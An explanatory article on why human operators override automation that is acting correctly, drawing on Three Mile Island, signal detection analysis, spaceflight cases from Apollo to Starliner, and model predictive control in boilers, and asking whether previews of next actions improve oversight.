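# Why operators override automation that is right, and whether showing its next actions helps

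## What it means to override automation that is right

Many people now supervise automation at work. Autopilots fly aircraft, control systems run chemical plants, and software proposes drug doses and trades shares, while a person, called the operator, watches and can step in. To override automation is to stop, change or replace an action it has taken or proposed. Office workers and programmers now do the same job with AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. Operators have the power to override because automation makes mistakes, but they also override actions that were right. One suspected reason is that they could not see what the system would do next.

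Operators overrode automation that was right at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which supplied about 1,000 gallons a minute, the right response to a leak. About two and a half minutes later an operator shut one pump down and throttled the other to under 100 gallons a minute. The water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and the crew had been trained to read a high level as a sign of too much water. Because water was escaping through the valve on top of that tank, the level no longer showed how much water the reactor held. The core overheated and was severely damaged. If the crew had left the pumps running, the stuck valve would have been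 a minor problem. Eight days later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told plants with reactors of the same make to ensure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) attributed the early shutdown of the pumps to the level reading.

### Four outcomes, and what counts as right

An action is either right or wrong, and the operator either lets it through or overrides it, which gives four outcomes.

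| | Operator lets it through | Operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | Right action accepted | Mistaken override |
| Wrong action | Missed error | Wrong action caught |

Whether an action was right depends on the evidence available at the time. Suppose a controller cools a furnace because three working sensors show overheating, and an operator reverses the action on a hunch. The override was mistaken even if the furnace survives because demand happened to drop a minute later. Judging by results would also be unfair to operators who made reasonable decisions that turned out badly. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a study of pilots and cockpit automation, describes reviewers who know how an accident ended and ask why nobody put the available data together.

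The evidence for judging an override includes whatever the operator knows and the automation lacks. If a technician has just radioed that the furnace sensors are off their mounts, the operator is right to reverse the controller, even though it responded correctly to its inputs.

By this standard, the Three Mile Island override was a mistake even without hindsight. Pressure kept falling while the coolant temperature held steady, which pointed to a leak. How much blame the crew deserves is a separate question. Their training had led them to focus on the level gauge, and according to a later NRC account, the reactor had no instrument to show whether water covered the core.

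### Disuse, misuse and trust

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe habits of this kind with two terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and misuse is overreliance on it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives an example of each. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Neither term exactly matches a cell of the table. For example, disuse includes the case of a pilot who never switches on a good system, where there is no action to override.

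Lee and See explain much of both through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Overtrust exceeds what the automation can do, distrust falls short of it, and calibrated trust matches it. Trust also has to rise and fall with how reliable the automation is in each situation, so Lee and See add resolution (whether large differences in capability produce large differences in trust) and specificity (whether trust tracks particular functions and moments). A pilot who trusts an autopilot equally in calm air and in heavy icing may trust it the right amount on average, but too little in calm air and too much in icing.

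Trust influences whether operators rely on automation, but does not fully determine it. Lee and See note that operators may trust a system and still leave it off, because they lack the time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than the system saves. An observer therefore cannot infer from an override that the operator distrusts the system, let alone why.

### What the operator cannot see

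Pilots who spoke to Woods and Sarter about their automated cockpits kept raising the same questions: What is it doing now? Why did it do this? How did I get into this mode? What will it do next? How do I stop it? The researcher Earl Wiener had already recorded several of these in the 1980s.

Three different gaps in knowledge lie behind these. An operator may not know what the automation is doing, why it is doing it, or what it will do next, and a display can fill any one of these gaps while leaving the others open. A driver whose navigation system announces a left turn in 200 metres knows the next action and has no idea of the reason. A cockpit display that reads "climb" gives the present mode and leaves the crew to work out when the aircraft will level off. Next-action opacity is the operator's inability to tell what the automation will do next. (A later model of levels of transparency in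 displays makes much the same three-way split.)

Woods and Sarter tie this gap to what they call automation surprises, in which a crew finds that the automation has done something unexpected or failed to do something expected. They say surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, when users have an incomplete picture of how it works, and when it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour relative to the state of the world. Crews mostly discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's motion and seldom from the displays, and by then they could have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter therefore asked for displays that show what should happen next and when, with the moving map used for horizontal navigation as the model. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, still asks designers to indicate impending transitions clearly,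 so that supervisors know what to expect.

None of this yet shows that opacity causes mistaken overrides. In Woods and Sarter's typical examples, the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun its descent, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and the crew is late to make a necessary intervention. These examples are evidence that poor feedback about what the automation will do next delays necessary interventions. It is plausible that a surprised operator will also stop an action that was right, but that needs separate evidence.

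Showing the automation's next actions would probably not have helped at Three Mile Island. The crew could see that the pumps were running and had every reason to expect them to keep running, but they misjudged the state of the plant. A notice that injection would continue at 1,000 gallons a minute might even have made them shut the pumps down sooner, since they feared filling the system completely. A forecast of how much water the core would hold could have helped if it didn't depend on the same level gauge the crew relied on.

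Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave an earlier reason to doubt that seeing an action is enough. She observed that engineers install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. The operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her partial remedy was to have the computer use methods, and work at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She also cited an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

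### Why fewer overrides can mean worse oversight

An action preview is any display that shows, before the automation acts, what it will do, when, or with what effect. A fall in overrides after a preview is introduced does not by itself show that the preview succeeded. Suppose that of 1,000 actions, 950 are right and 50 are wrong, and that a mistaken override does 1 unit of harm while a missed error does 10.

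| | No preview | Preview A | Preview B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right actions overridden | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong actions overridden | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong actions missed | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| All overrides | 120 | 10 | 60 |
| Total cost | 180 | 455 | 65 |

Preview A nearly eliminates mistaken overrides but more than doubles the total cost. Operators who use it come close to rubber-stamping, which means approving actions without examining them well enough to catch a wrong one. Approving all 1,000 actions unread would give a total cost of 500. Accuracy hides this problem because operators with preview A make the correct decision 95% of the time, against 91% without a preview. Approving everything would also score 95%, since 95% of the actions are right.

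The ranking depends partly on the weight given to each kind of mistake. If a missed error counted less than about 2.1 times as much as a mistaken override, preview A would rank above no preview. Preview B ranks above no preview whatever the weights, because it reduces both kinds of mistake.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick signals out of noise, measures an operator's sensitivity and bias separately. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right actions from wrong ones, and bias is the readiness to override regardless of whether the action is right. Let H be the share of wrong actions that the operator overrides, F the share of right actions that the operator overrides, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The lower c is, the more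 readily the operator overrides. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task and distinguishes it from intervention, which also requires the opportunity and the means to act.

Without a preview, H is 40/50 and F is 80/950, so d′ is about 2.22 and c about 0.27. Preview B raises d′ to 3.43 and c only to 0.43, so its operators are better at telling right actions from wrong ones. Preview A raises c to 1.92 and lowers d′ to 1.28. If it had only made operators more reluctant to override, with sensitivity unchanged, an operator who overrode 5 right actions would still have caught about 18 of the 50 wrong ones.

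Real displays can change bias without changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked unaided, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations required less evidence before they declared a theme present. The estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in bias. The task was a puzzle, so the result applies to supervising a machine only by analogy.

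The shift can also be towards rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, each with an account of the steps supposedly behind it. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors however detailed the account, partly because the contradicting evidence was always visible. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while two of the five models barely changed. This shows that more information about correct work can make a judge more likely to reject it, though the study did not test people or previews of next actions.

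The best level of bias depends on how accurate the person is relative to the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, finds that a neutral stance works best when the two are about equally accurate, and that a bias towards accepting the AI's advice helps when the AI is more accurate.

### Other reasons to override a right action

Operators may mistakenly override automation because they can't see what it will do next, but there are at least six rival explanations. A preview of its next actions would help more with some of these than with others.

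Past errors are the most obvious reason operators override automation that is right. An operator who watched a controller fail last month may stop it today when it is right. Psychologists have documented a form of this called algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperforms them. A preview of the controller's next actions would help such an operator only if it showed that today's action is sound or that today's conditions differ from those of the failure.

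False alarms work similarly but come from a design choice. Parasuraman and Riley named them as a common cause of disuse and traced them to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the condition arises once in 1,000 checks, and the alarm catches nearly every instance but also sounds wrongly on 1 check in 100. About ten in eleven alarms will then be false. An operator who dismisses them all will usually be right but occasionally disastrously wrong, and showing the operator what the alarm will do next doesn't change that.

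Sometimes the operator has information that the automation lacks. Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, describes automation whose actions were right for its model of the world but not for the situation it was actually in. Overriding it is then correct, but an analyst who looks only at the automation's logs will count the override as a mistake. A good preview might produce more such overrides by letting the operator spot the mismatch sooner.

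Accountability can encourage operators to override automation regardless of what its display shows. If operators must answer for every missed error, and nobody counts mistaken overrides, their safest choice is to stop the machine. The law can also encourage overriding. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this requirement gives providers a reason to design systems that encourage people to discount correct outputs. The paper makes a legal argument about incentives and does not measure what overseers do.

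Professional pride can also lead operators to override automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators would turn the automatic control off at night unless managers stayed to watch. She connected this with skill, which gives operators status and confidence that they can take over when necessary. Her anecdote does not show whether the plant ran worse under manual control. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists a related problem, too much faith in one's own ability, along with too little trust in the system, among the reasons people override accurate outputs.

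The last rival explanation, fear of having to take over late, is the hardest to separate from opacity. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over suddenly can't prepare this way and has to act on minimal information. Woods and Sarter describe automation that silently compensates for a growing problem, such as ice on a wing, until it nears its limits and the crew must take over an aircraft that is already difficult to control. An operator who knows this may reasonably step in early, while control is still easy, and so may override automation that was about to do the right thing. A preview could give that operator a reason to wait if it showed when the automation would act and how much room the operator would still have to step in if it didn't.

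## Launch and spaceflight: countdowns, automatic landings and Starliner

Much of the automation in spaceflight runs from a script. Engineers settle the order of actions months ahead and controllers rehearse it, so they usually know what the system should do next. Crews and controllers have often overridden scripted systems anyway, and the reasons they gave mostly had little to do with what they could see. This suggests that not knowing the automation's next action isn't the main reason people override it. The evidence is weak, because it comes from a handful of flights and rehearsals, many of them described by people who took part, and nobody compared crews who had a preview with crews who didn't. Much of it concerns landings and work in orbit rather than launch. The controlled comparisons use laboratory versions of spaceflight tasks.

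### Countdowns with known stopping points

NASA's Space Launch System is the rocket that carries the Artemis missions to the Moon. A computer on the ground, called the ground launch sequencer, runs the last ten minutes of its countdown. It follows a fixed list of steps, such as retracting the arm the crew used to board and switching the rocket to its own batteries. It also compares readings from the rocket with preset limits, called launch commit criteria, and stops the clock if a reading falls outside them. At T-33 seconds it hands control to the flight computers on board, which run the ignition sequence. The clock can pause, so T-33 seconds marks a point in the countdown sequence rather than a time of day.

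NASA also decides in advance what a stop will lead to. Astronomy's *Artemis 2 wet dress rehearsal* (2026) gives the rules:

| When the problem arises | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| At T-6 minutes | Hold for as long as the launch window lasts |
| Between T-6 minutes and T-90 seconds | Hold for up to three minutes, then go back to T-10 minutes |
| Between T-90 seconds and T-33 seconds | Go back to T-10 minutes |
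| After the handover at T-33 seconds | Give up for the day |

An operator who knows these rules can tell what the sequencer will do next and which readings would stop it. Few automated systems offer such a complete preview, but a countdown can because it has only one intended path.

On 20 June 2022 NASA rehearsed the Artemis I countdown with a fully fuelled rocket. Liquid hydrogen began to leak where the rocket connects to its launch platform, from a line that carries hydrogen away after it has cooled the engines. An operator opened a vent valve when the hydrogen concentration reached 3.9%, just under the 4% limit. The team tried warming the connection and chilling it again, which didn't help, and eventually closed the valve that fed the leaking line. That stopped the leak, but without the flow of hydrogen the engines could not get cold enough to start, so the sequencer would have stopped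 the count.

Controllers therefore masked the checks, so the sequencer registered the failed criteria but kept counting. NASA's *Artemis I WDR Update* describes this as masking data associated with the leak. *Artemis 1 launch team overcomes obstacles to complete WDR test objectives*, a more detailed account by Sloss, explains that the masked checks concerned the engines' readiness to start.

The team chose the masking to suit the test, not because anyone distrusted the sequencer. The rehearsal was due to end before ignition, and engineers had already taken the engines through the full start sequence twice at another site. The team wanted to exercise the ground systems, including the handover to the onboard computers. Before resuming the count, engineers tried the altered procedure in a second control room and checked that it would not damage the rocket. Stopping would have been right on a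 launch day, but it served no purpose in this rehearsal, so the override was correct given what the controllers knew.

They also knew that the flight computers would cut off the count. Nobody can mask those computers' checks, so the onboard sequence was bound to find the engines unready as soon as it started at T-30 seconds. It cut off the count at T-29.98 seconds, and the ground sequencer stopped the clock at T-29. Phil Weber, a senior engineer on the launch team, told Sloss that this was no surprise.

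The Artemis II rehearsal in February 2026 ended much earlier, at T-5 minutes 15 seconds. Hydrogen had again leaked at the connection to the launch platform. The team paused for several hours to let the hardware warm up and the seals settle, then filled all the tanks. During the final ten minutes the sequencer recorded a spike in the leak, and the count stopped. NASA's *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal* (2026) reports that controllers then began making the rocket safe and draining it. They gave up their planned practice of the holds and the return to T-10 minutes.

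Both teams knew how the sequencer would respond to a failed check. The 2022 team had shut off its leak and was dealing only with the after-effects, whereas in 2026 hydrogen was still escaping. That difference is enough to explain why the 2022 team continued and the 2026 team stopped. Two rehearsals can't rule out other explanations, but neither is evidence that the teams acted as they did because they couldn't tell what the automation would do.

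### How Apollo crews saw where the computer was steering

The Apollo lunar module showed its commander where the computer would land, as Ragsdale (2019) explains in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*. During the approach, the computer displayed an angle called the landing point designator. The commander moved his head until two scales, one etched on the inside of his window and one on the outside, lined up. He then looked past the mark for that angle to see the place the computer was steering toward. His crewmate read the figures aloud. "700, down 21, 43" meant that the module was 700 feet up and sinking at 21 feet per second, and that the commander should look past the 43-degree mark. If he disliked the spot, he could press a key and tilt his joystick to move the target while the computer kept flying.

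The commander had a choice of programs for the landing. P65 was fully automatic and descended at 3 feet per second until touchdown. In P66, the computer worked the throttle while the commander tilted the module to control its sideways and forward motion. He set the descent rate with a switch, and each click changed it by one foot per second. In P67, he controlled everything himself, but NASA abandoned it before Apollo 11 because simulations showed it was too much work. All six crews that landed used P66, and NASA eventually deleted the other two programs to make room in the computer's memory.

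On Apollo 11, in July 1969, a navigation error carried the module about 3 nautical miles past its target, over rough ground around West Crater. According to NASA's postflight analysis, the designator at first indicated a landing short of the crater. Later the module seemed to be heading into a field of rocks just past the crater. The designator angle was changing quickly, sloping ground introduced errors, and computer alarms kept Neil Armstrong from studying the view. At 410 feet, still moving forward at 50 feet per second, he took over in P66. He landed about 1,100 feet farther along the flight path than the computer would have, and 400 feet to the side.

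The detour used up fuel. The module touched down 40 to 50 seconds before its tanks would have run dry, and 20 to 30 seconds before the crew would have had to either land at once or abort. The landing took 52 to 62 seconds longer than NASA had predicted for an automatic one.

Armstrong was nevertheless right to override Apollo 11's computer, because he had information that it lacked. It was steering towards coordinates and could not detect boulders, while he could see them scattered across the ground. Ragsdale thinks a landing under P65 would probably have ended in a crash, and blames the navigation error. But that error would have done no harm over smooth ground, so it was the terrain that justified the override. The designator probably helped Armstrong by giving him some warning of where the computer was going, but its uncertainty also delayed his decision.

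Apollo 12 is harder to classify. Its guidance was within about 600 feet of the target, and Pete Conrad could see this through the window. For most of the approach, the preview let him correct the automation without replacing it: he moved the target several times, by up to 436 feet at a time, and left the computer flying. He then switched to manual control and landed about 420 feet short of the computer's final target to be closer to Surveyor III, an uncrewed probe that had landed there earlier. NASA had made precise landing one of the mission's objectives. Continuing with the automatic guidance might also have been safe, but that would not make his choice a mistake.

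Opacity may have had some influence on commanders' decisions to take over in the last few hundred feet. Once the landing site lay directly below, the computer replaced the designator with altitude, descent rate and forward speed, so the preview disappeared just as the module was about to land. However, commanders usually chose P66 at around 500 feet, which gave them control over where to set down. They accepted automation that made up for what they couldn't see. After dust hid the surface during the Apollo 12 landing, NASA changed P66 so that the computer could cancel sideways and forward drift while the commander controlled the descent.

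### The Space Shuttle's unused automatic landing

The Space Shuttle also had an automatic landing system, but in 135 flights no crew let it land the vehicle. The closest any crew came was on STS-3, the third flight, in March 1982. The plan was for the commander, Jack Lousma, to test the system on the approach to White Sands in New Mexico and take over before touchdown. He did both, so he was not rejecting what the automation was doing when he took over.

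Accounts of that landing contradict each other. Lousma, the commander, gives his in *Edited Oral History Transcript* (2010). SpaceRef's *NASA Lessons Learned* (2003) reproduces a NASA entry from 1992, and AmericaSpace's *Not a Good Place* (2022) draws on interviews with other astronauts and managers.

| Account | Takeover altitude | How the approach was going |
|---|---|---|
| Lousma | 150–200 feet | On the glide path, but too fast and slightly right of centre |
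| SpaceRef | 125 feet | On energy and trajectory |
| Ragsdale | About 125 feet | Severe oscillation after the switch to manual control |
| AmericaSpace | 500 feet | Apparently well until seconds before touchdown |

Lousma complained about the speedbrakes, panels that open to increase drag. He said they closed as soon as he engaged the system at exactly 285 knots, so the Shuttle accelerated, and then they opened too far and slowed it below 285 knots. That low speed triggered a software rule that closed them completely at 4,000 feet, whereas a pilot would have waited until 2,500 feet. The Shuttle therefore reached the final part of its approach too fast. According to the NASA entry, the system was flying correctly and the pilot had trouble getting back "into the loop". The two accounts agree that the Shuttle was on its intended path but contradict each other on its energy, which depends on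 speed. Lousma's account explains the mechanism in more detail, though he was defending his own landing 28 years afterwards.

Witnesses also disagree about why the nose pitched up after the main wheels touched. Lousma blamed unstable control software. Charlie Bolden, an astronaut who had worked on the automatic system, said Lousma had moved the stick far enough to disengage automatic control of roll but not of pitch, so the computer was still controlling the nose. Lousma, however, recalled taking over with a pushbutton. If Bolden was right, the crew lacked information about the current control mode, which a preview of the flight path would not have given them.

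The speedbrakes did surprise Lousma, because in the simulators where he trained they had moved in small steps, much as a pilot would move them. The simulators had poor preview fidelity, meaning that they did not accurately show what the automation would do. Even so, he did not override the system early. He was about to take control of the speedbrakes when he felt them open again, and he let the system continue because this was a test flight and he judged it safe.

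Lousma gave the danger of a late takeover as the reason for ending development of the system. The Shuttle landed as a glider and could not climb away for a second attempt. If the automation failed close to the ground, a pilot who had only been monitoring might not have time to get back into active control. Arnold Aldrich, a former head of the Shuttle programme, described the same concern among the crews. AmericaSpace quotes him as saying they worried about a glitch at the critical moment that would force them to take back control, not that the system would fly badly.

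The crew feared that the automation would suddenly depart from its plan, which is a different problem from not knowing the plan. A display of the automation's planned flight path for the next ten seconds could have eased that fear only if it also gave early warning of a failure, while the pilot still had time to respond. *Space Shuttle autoland design* (Tsikalas, 1982) describes another remedy. The designers made the automatic flight path resemble the one a pilot would fly, so that taking over would be safer. Bainbridge similarly suggested that computers use methods their operators can follow. The abrupt speedbrake movements on STS-3 made the automatic flight less like a pilot's.

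Some astronauts thought that people were better at flying spacecraft than computers were. When NASA was considering a successor to the Shuttle that would fly without a pilot, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, who had flown on five Shuttle missions, argued that a problem could fool a computer far more easily than it could fool a crew. The Los Angeles Times article *Computer May Be NASA Pilot of Future* reported this as the general view of the astronaut corps. Showing astronauts the computer's next action would not answer that objection.

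The 1992 NASA entry drew the opposite lesson from STS-3 and recommended testing the automatic system all the way to a stop on the runway, because a crew might be unable to land after a longer mission. The Shuttle's record is therefore better evidence of disuse than of mistaken overrides. Even the disuse is hard to judge, because the system never had the tests that could have shown whether it landed more safely than a pilot.

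### Starliner's readable script

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule designed to carry crews to the International Space Station, took scripted automation further. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2021) describes it from the point of view of the flight directors who ran its first mission. Three programs called sequencers control the spacecraft from launch until it powers down after landing. Two handle its movement and pointing, and the third handles everything else. Each waits for a trigger, such as a given distance from the station or time since the last action, and then issues the next command. In a normal flight the crew does nothing until after landing, when it releases the parachutes. NASA reserved that step for the crew because it feared software might release the parachutes too early.

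The flight controllers could read the script because its source was a plain file, in something close to English, that listed what the sequencers would do. The operations team owned this file, so the people who would supervise the automation also shaped its behaviour. They began running simulations with a draft about a year before the first flight and revised it as they learned. In flight, they could also inhibit a single step, force the sequencer past a trigger that had failed to register, or jump to another sequence such as an emergency landing.

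Training showed that the control room needed someone who understood the automation as a whole, as well as an owner for the file. The job went to the flight activities officer, who had drawn up the timelines for crew and ground on earlier missions. The officers built displays that tracked the sequencers' progress. They also learned to predict where a spacecraft fault would later leave the automation stuck, for instance because it was waiting for a signal from a broken part. A script gives the next action when everything works, but finding that action after a failure takes further reasoning.

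One simulation showed how difficult that reasoning can be. The team was practising the flight from undocking to landing when a fault meant one step would not work properly, so the controllers inhibited it. They did not realise that the step was tied to a trigger that made the later commands wait. With the trigger gone, the sequencer ran those commands immediately and stopped only when it reached the next unmet condition. The spacecraft began configuring itself for re-entry too soon, and the team had to undo the changes by hand.

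The controllers had a sensible reason to intervene and had access to the script, but they had no preview of what the automation would do after their override. A tool that recalculated the sequence without the removed step and listed the commands about to run would have exposed the problem before anyone acted. This is the clearest case in the spaceflight record of operators being unable to see what automation would do next, though here that was a result of the override, not its cause.

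Starliner's first real flight, which carried no crew, exposed a different limit. On 20 December 2019, a software error set the capsule's mission clock to start about 11 hours before liftoff. The engine burn to put the capsule into a stable orbit was due at a fixed time on that clock, so the software calculated that this time had already passed. Dempsey and colleagues say each sequencer behaved as expected given the wrong input. Reading the script would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the clock, but a display of the time left until each action would have shown the burn as hours overdue.

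Controllers were clearly right to send commands for a manual burn, but interference on the satellite link kept them from fully synchronising the sequencers in time, and the capsule began its burn pointing the wrong way. It reached a safe orbit but used too much propellant to go on to the station. Two days later it re-entered and landed automatically, with the planned release of the parachutes as the only human command. The controllers no longer trusted one calculation but were still willing to rely on the rest of the system.

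Dempsey and colleagues do not report how many times controllers intervened, with or without the readable file or the new console position. It is plausible from their account that both helped controllers to intervene well, but we cannot tell from it by how much.

### From range safety officers to autonomous termination

A rocket that strays off course can kill people on the ground, so launch sites have traditionally had an officer who could order it destroyed, overriding its own guidance. *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* (Null, Daiker and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with officers and a review of procedures at several sites to give design advice. It found that officers often had to decide within seconds, but it did not test whether any display improved their decisions. One display at Wallops previews the rocket's instantaneous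 impact point, which is where it would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment.

Rocket Lab launched the first test flight of its Electron rocket from New Zealand in May 2017, and safety officials destroyed the rocket although it was flying correctly. Four minutes after launch, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket, and the officials ended the flight as their procedures required. SpaceNews reports that the company's investigation found the rocket had been on its planned course. A contractor had misconfigured the tracking equipment, and Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017) quotes the company's chief executive blaming "an incorrect tick box".

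This is the closest case to a mistaken override in the launch record, but the officials' decision was defensible. They had lost the data they relied on, and a rocket they could not track might have been heading anywhere. Rocket Lab's own equipment was still receiving good data, so the decision looks worse if the officials could have consulted that data in time. Either way, they knew what the rocket was supposed to do next but not what it was doing at that moment.

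The rule they followed sensibly favors termination, because destroying a good uncrewed rocket wastes money, while failing to destroy a bad one can kill people. Engineers likewise designed termination systems for uncrewed rockets mainly to make sure they fire when needed, with fewer safeguards against firing by accident (NASA, 2023). On a crewed rocket, an accidental destruct command could keep the escape system from saving the crew, so NASA requires that no combination of two faults can set off the charges.

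Computers on the rocket have largely replaced the officer. An autonomous flight safety system compares data from onboard sensors with rules written before the launch and can end the flight without a human command. SpaceX first relied on one in February 2017, on a supply mission to the space station. According to Defense Daily, the US Space Force set 1 October 2025 as the deadline for rockets on its ranges to carry such systems.

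Before letting these units decide whether to destroy a rocket, the industry flew them in shadow mode, in which automation computes its actions without carrying them out so that people can compare them with what was done. NASA describes one such test on a Minotaur 1 rocket at Wallops. The unit tracked a normal flight, and engineers fed it a simulated signal that the rocket had gone off course. Preliminary data indicated that it issued its simulated destruct command at the right time. SpaceX also flew successive versions while human officers kept control. Phipps's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration* quotes Jay Reid, a safety analyst, as saying that preparing for these flights and studying the data afterwards gave the launch ranges confidence and helped them refine the rules.

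The simulated fault was an important part of the Minotaur test because a normal flight can't show whether a unit would catch a rocket that went off course. If the unit stays silent, that shows only that it would not have destroyed that rocket. Even if a unit stayed silent through 30 normal flights, the true rate of false destruct commands could still be almost 10% per flight, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reports of the shadow flights don't include how often the units and the officers disagreed, so the only evidence that confidence grew is the word of the people involved.

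Shadow running also let people compare the automation's decisions with their own, and, unusually, they used the results to remove themselves from the decision. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety* explains that on launches that use the autonomous system, ground transmitters can no longer destroy the rocket and the flight control officer no longer has that task. Safety staff still require a display on launch day, but they cannot use it to override the system.

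## Process control: controllers whose right moves look wrong

Many refineries, chemical plants and paper mills rely on controllers that recalculate their moves, often every minute, instead of following a script that engineers wrote months earlier, as a countdown does. The standard method is model predictive control (MPC), which dates from about 1980. An MPC controller can adjust many valves at once, sometimes in ways that an experienced operator would not. Engineers who install these systems have long complained that operators switch off controllers that are working properly.

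### How the controller chooses its next move

An MPC controller contains a mathematical model of the plant. The model links the quantities the controller tries to keep within limits, such as a temperature, to the ones it can adjust, which are mostly valves. It also includes disturbances that the controller can measure but not change, such as the outside air temperature. In each cycle the controller goes through four steps:

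1. It measures the plant and predicts how it would respond to different sequences of valve moves over a fixed period ahead, called the horizon.
2. It finds the sequence with the lowest cost that keeps within the limits.
3. It carries out only the first move of that sequence.
4. It measures the plant again and solves the whole problem from the start.

For one valve and one measured quantity, a typical cost function is

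J = q Σ (yₖ − r)² + s Σ (uₖ − uₖ₋₁)²

Here J is the total penalty, k counts the steps into the future, yₖ is the predicted value of the measured quantity at step k, and r is its target. The valve setting at step k is uₖ, so uₖ − uₖ₋₁ is the size of a move. The first sum runs over the whole horizon, and the second over the steps at which the controller may move the valve. The weights q and s set the penalties for missing the target and for moving the valve. With many valves and measurements, matrices replace the two weights.

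Engineers choose the weights, and their choice strongly affects how the controller responds. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, simulated the same change of target with five values of the movement weight, from 0.1 to 1,000, and got five different kinds of response. Whether a move is right therefore depends on the priorities behind the weights. An operator who cares more than the engineers did about limiting wear on a valve may object to a move without misunderstanding the plant.

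A model predictive control (MPC) controller may calculate 60 to 120 future moves for one variable, then carry out one and discard the rest, as Guerlain, Jamieson and Bullemer (2005) explain in *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same*, a patent for a control-room display. The controller therefore already has a plan of its next actions and a forecast of their effects, so a designer only has to put them on a screen to provide a preview.

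However, the controller makes a new plan every cycle. If its model is accurate and nothing unexpected happens, the new plan will look much like the old one. But if the feedstock quality changes, the controller will rightly drop moves it had planned a minute earlier. This limits how accurately a preview can show the controller's future moves, as it does for AI agents that revise their plans while they work. An operator who expects the controller to follow the displayed plan exactly will think it has failed whenever it adapts.

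### A boiler that looks too full while it loses water

In a boiler, the right control move can look wrong. Many large boilers have a drum that holds both water and steam, with pumps feeding water in and steam leaving at the top. If the water level falls too low, the boiler's tubes can overheat. If it rises too high, water can get into the steam pipes and damage a turbine.

When a factory suddenly draws more steam, the pressure in the boiler drum drops. The steam bubbles in the water expand and more water boils, so the level rises even though the drum is losing water faster than before. Engineers call this swell. The controller should add water to replace what is leaving as steam, but to an operator watching the level gauge, it seems to be filling a drum that is already too full.

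Suppose the extra demand removes the equivalent of 10 mm of water a minute, and swell immediately lifts the level by 60 mm, then halves every minute. The table gives the gauge reading, in millimetres above or below normal, for three responses.

| Minutes after the demand rises | Add water at once to match the steam | Leave the feedwater alone | Cut the feedwater by 10 mm a minute for two minutes, then match the steam |
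|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +60 | +60 | +60 |
| 1 | +30 | +20 | +10 |
| 2 | +15 | −5 | −25 |
| 4 | +4 | −36 | −36 |
| 6 | +1 | −59 | −39 |

An operator is most likely to step in at the start, when the gauge reads 60 mm too high and the controller is opening the feedwater valve. Cutting the water seems to work at first. A minute later the level is only 10 mm too high, whereas it would have been 30 mm too high under the controller. But once the swell has faded, the drum is short of water.

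The cost function shows why the length of the horizon matters. Take only the first term, with q equal to 1 and one prediction a minute. Over one minute, adding water costs 900 and cutting it costs 100, so cutting looks far better. Over six minutes, adding water costs about 1,200 and cutting it about 6,100. A real controller would compare many more sequences than these two and might add the water more gradually. (Many boilers use a simpler controller that matches feedwater to steam flow, but its moves can look wrong for the same reason.)

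As at Three Mile Island, a preview of the action alone could make matters worse, because "feedwater will increase" is what the operator fears. A predicted level curve would help more, because it would show the level returning to normal while the controller adds water. A second curve, predicting the level if the operator cut the feedwater, would reveal the shortage that the gauge does not show for the first minute.

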